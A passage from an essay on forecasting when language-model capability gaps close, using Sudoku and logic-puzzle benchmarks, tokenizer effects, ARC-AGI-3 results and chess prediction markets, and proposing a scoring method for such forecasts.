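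The question about training does better. Unusual Sudokus often start with no digits at all, while an ordinary one needs at least 17, and models sometimes complained that information was missing. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary Sudoku with less familiar puzzles. These are some of GPT-5's results, out of five puzzles at each level:

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
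|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Tents | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Light Up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Galaxies | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 solved most of the hard Sudokus but none of the hard puzzles of the other three types. You would expect this if its training included more Sudoku, although "hard" may not mean the same for each type. GPT-5 also solved none of the easy Sudokus, which can't be because they were too difficult. It used about 800 tokens on each easy Sudoku, compared with 7,250 on each normal one, so it may have answered too quickly, or something may have been wrong with the test.

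Experiments with small networks provide more direct evidence of the causes. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) reports that a transformer solved 94.21% of Sudokus after training on a solver's steps in logical order. Without those steps, training failed. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Davis, Haller and colleagues changed the number of dependent steps instead. Their network has 800,000 parameters and runs the same four layers sixteen times before each deduction. When they ran the layers only once, accuracy on very hard Sudokus fell from 99.9% to 48%, and four times as much training didn't make up the difference.

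A smaller Sudoku isn't always easier for a model. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the open model GPT-OSS-20B solved four-by-four puzzles perfectly but was unreliable on full-sized ones. HRM and TRM, two small networks designed for such puzzles, solved none of the four-by-four ones. The smaller puzzles need fewer steps, but these networks hadn't trained on them.

Large models improved quickly at Sudoku in 2026. By March, GPT-5 led Sudoku-Bench's nine-by-nine category with 25.7%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. On the very hard puzzles that Davis and colleagues use, three leading models scored 0% in April, but in October GPT-6 Astra scored 68% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 44%. A forecaster could have used the four questions to identify most of what made Sudoku hard, but not to predict that scores would jump this much within six months.

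### Three predictions and what happened

In the essay on GPT-3, Gwern wrote that moving away from byte-pair encoding was increasingly urgent. About three years later, Gwern thought developers were probably right not to worry, because some future model would read bytes, use a better tokenizer or handle much longer texts for other reasons, and token problems would then be of only historical interest.

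The main prediction has largely come true, but it was wrong about how this would happen, because models learned to rhyme while still reading byte-pair tokens. Calling the problem a "footnote" was also premature, since ChatGPT still miscounted letters in 2026. The prediction had no deadline, so it could hardly have been proved wrong.

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI, so that even a model that solved a game would need more actions than a person. Within months, Astra was using an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as close to all or nothing, because a model that works out a game's rules then plays about as efficiently as people do.

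The question about written steps might have helped here, because a model that can reason at length before each move can replace trial and error with thought. The count of actions doesn't include that reasoning.

Some forecasts about chess include both probabilities and deadlines. Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?* is a play-money prediction market, where the price of each bet serves as a probability. The market's creator, who has a FIDE rating of about 1900, plays White against each new model and gives it the game in PGN and FEN notation on every turn. A model loses if it makes three illegal moves or uses outside tools.

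No model had won by April 2026, and only Meta's Muse Spark had lost because of illegal moves. GPT-5.5 then lost as well. It gave away a pawn in the opening but found a clever way to avoid losing a piece, though its opponent could still have won one and missed the chance. GPT-5.5 could have reached an endgame with an extra pawn, but it blundered and lost by checkmate on move 27.

The table gives the odds that at least one model announced before each year will win. The early odds date from before 2026.

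| Announced before | Early odds | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 21% |
| 2028 | 69% | 46% |
| 2029 | 85% | 78% |
| 2030 | 91% | 79% |

Traders had thus expected faster progress than they saw. Early on, they also gave a 20% chance that a model announced before 2026 would win, but none did. Such odds are rough estimates. In April, for example, traders gave an 80% chance that an open-weight model announced before 2030 would win, one point higher than the chance they gave for any model at all.

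By April, the traders may have become too pessimistic, giving Gemini 4 a 27% chance of winning. ChessBenchLLM's rough estimate of about 2132 on the FIDE scale for one version implies an expected score of 0.79 against a player rated 1900.

Traders also lost confidence in a harder goal, that a language model would beat a chess player rated above 2700 by the end of 2028. Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* put the chance at 67% in January 2025 and 43% by February 2026. Accrue, a site that lists such markets, showed 42% in June.

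### How long a gap lasts

Knowing why a gap exists is little help in predicting when it will close. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested models released since 2022 on 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Models from before late 2024 solved almost nothing, o3 reached 3.0% in early 2025, and scores rose sharply from November 2025. Anyone extending the trend in mid-2025 would have predicted several more years of failure.

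The gap in grid games closed even faster. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% at its release to 30.2% on 24 July 2026, and Astra's results followed in September. Progress in chess was much less regular. In 2023, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini told readers they should be very surprised that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game without illegal moves. Three years later, leading models had reached only the level of strong amateurs.

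Part of this contrast comes from differences in human baselines and scoring scales. ARC Prize compares models with typical members of the public and has a maximum score of 100%, while the chess market compares them with a strong club player, using ratings that have no upper limit. One language model had already matched casual chess players by 2023.

Single mistakes also matter more in chess, where losing a piece often means losing the game. A wasted action in a grid game usually makes the player only a little less efficient.

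The remaining difference may come from how much effort developers put into each kind of game. Games with unknown rules resemble the work that developers want their agents to do, while Epoch AI says that chess has little broader significance. Queen, which has a built-in chess network, shows how strong a small model can become when researchers set out to build a chess player. Developers disclose too little about their training to confirm this explanation. Another possible explanation is that raw calculation works better in some games than in others. *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* tested the prediction that models would improve less at complex games than at ones they could solve by brute force, and found mild support for it.

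Money also influenced tokenizer design. OpenAI kept its tokenizer despite complaints about bad poetry, but changed it for Codex, its programming model, because tokens suited to code let the model read more of a program at once. A forecaster estimating how long a gap will last therefore needs to ask who would pay to close it, and whether training for another purpose might close it anyway.

An error can also outlast its cause. A spelling mistake led GPT-3 to claim that no African country's name begins with K. Websites repeated the claim, and in 2023 a search engine presented it as an answer. A later model that reads single letters could still learn the falsehood from those pages, and examining its tokenizer would not reveal the cause.

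### The objection that hindsight is cheap

A sceptic can reply that these explanations are too easy to produce. Almost any failure will fit at least one of the four broad causes, and anyone can explain a success by saying that training must have covered the task. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in their own approach. Biologists who explain an animal's traits by their purpose can produce incomplete or misleading accounts, and so can researchers who explain models this way.

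The objection also applies to the Sudoku example. It is easy to decide that columns matter little and dependent steps matter a lot once the scores are known.

Forecasts made before the results are known would test whether the four questions predict capability gaps. Forecasters could take a few dozen new tasks, estimate the probability that each will be a gap for the next generation of models, and publish the list. A standard score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² across the tasks, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the gap appeared and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The list should include tasks that the four questions mark as easy, because otherwise forecasters could score well by predicting failure everywhere.

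The score would mean little unless it were compared with the scores of simpler methods. One such method could be to assume that models find hard whatever people find hard, and another that models will keep failing at whatever they fail at now. If the four questions don't predict gaps better than these methods, they are of no use for prediction, even if they correctly explain past failures. Predicted dates need a separate score, since the puzzle results suggest that someone could be good at spotting gaps but poor at predicting when they will close.

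Predictions about what will fix a failure are harder to make up afterwards. If tokens cause the failure, showing the model the letters should help and a longer time limit should not. The 2020 diagnosis of GPT-3 had mixed results, because spacing out the letters improved anagrams but phonetic transcriptions did little for rhyme. *Embers of Autoregression* did better, with effects in the expected direction across several tasks and again in o1. But McCoy and colleagues looked for errors where they expected to find them, so their work doesn't show how often such reasoning would predict failures that don't occur.
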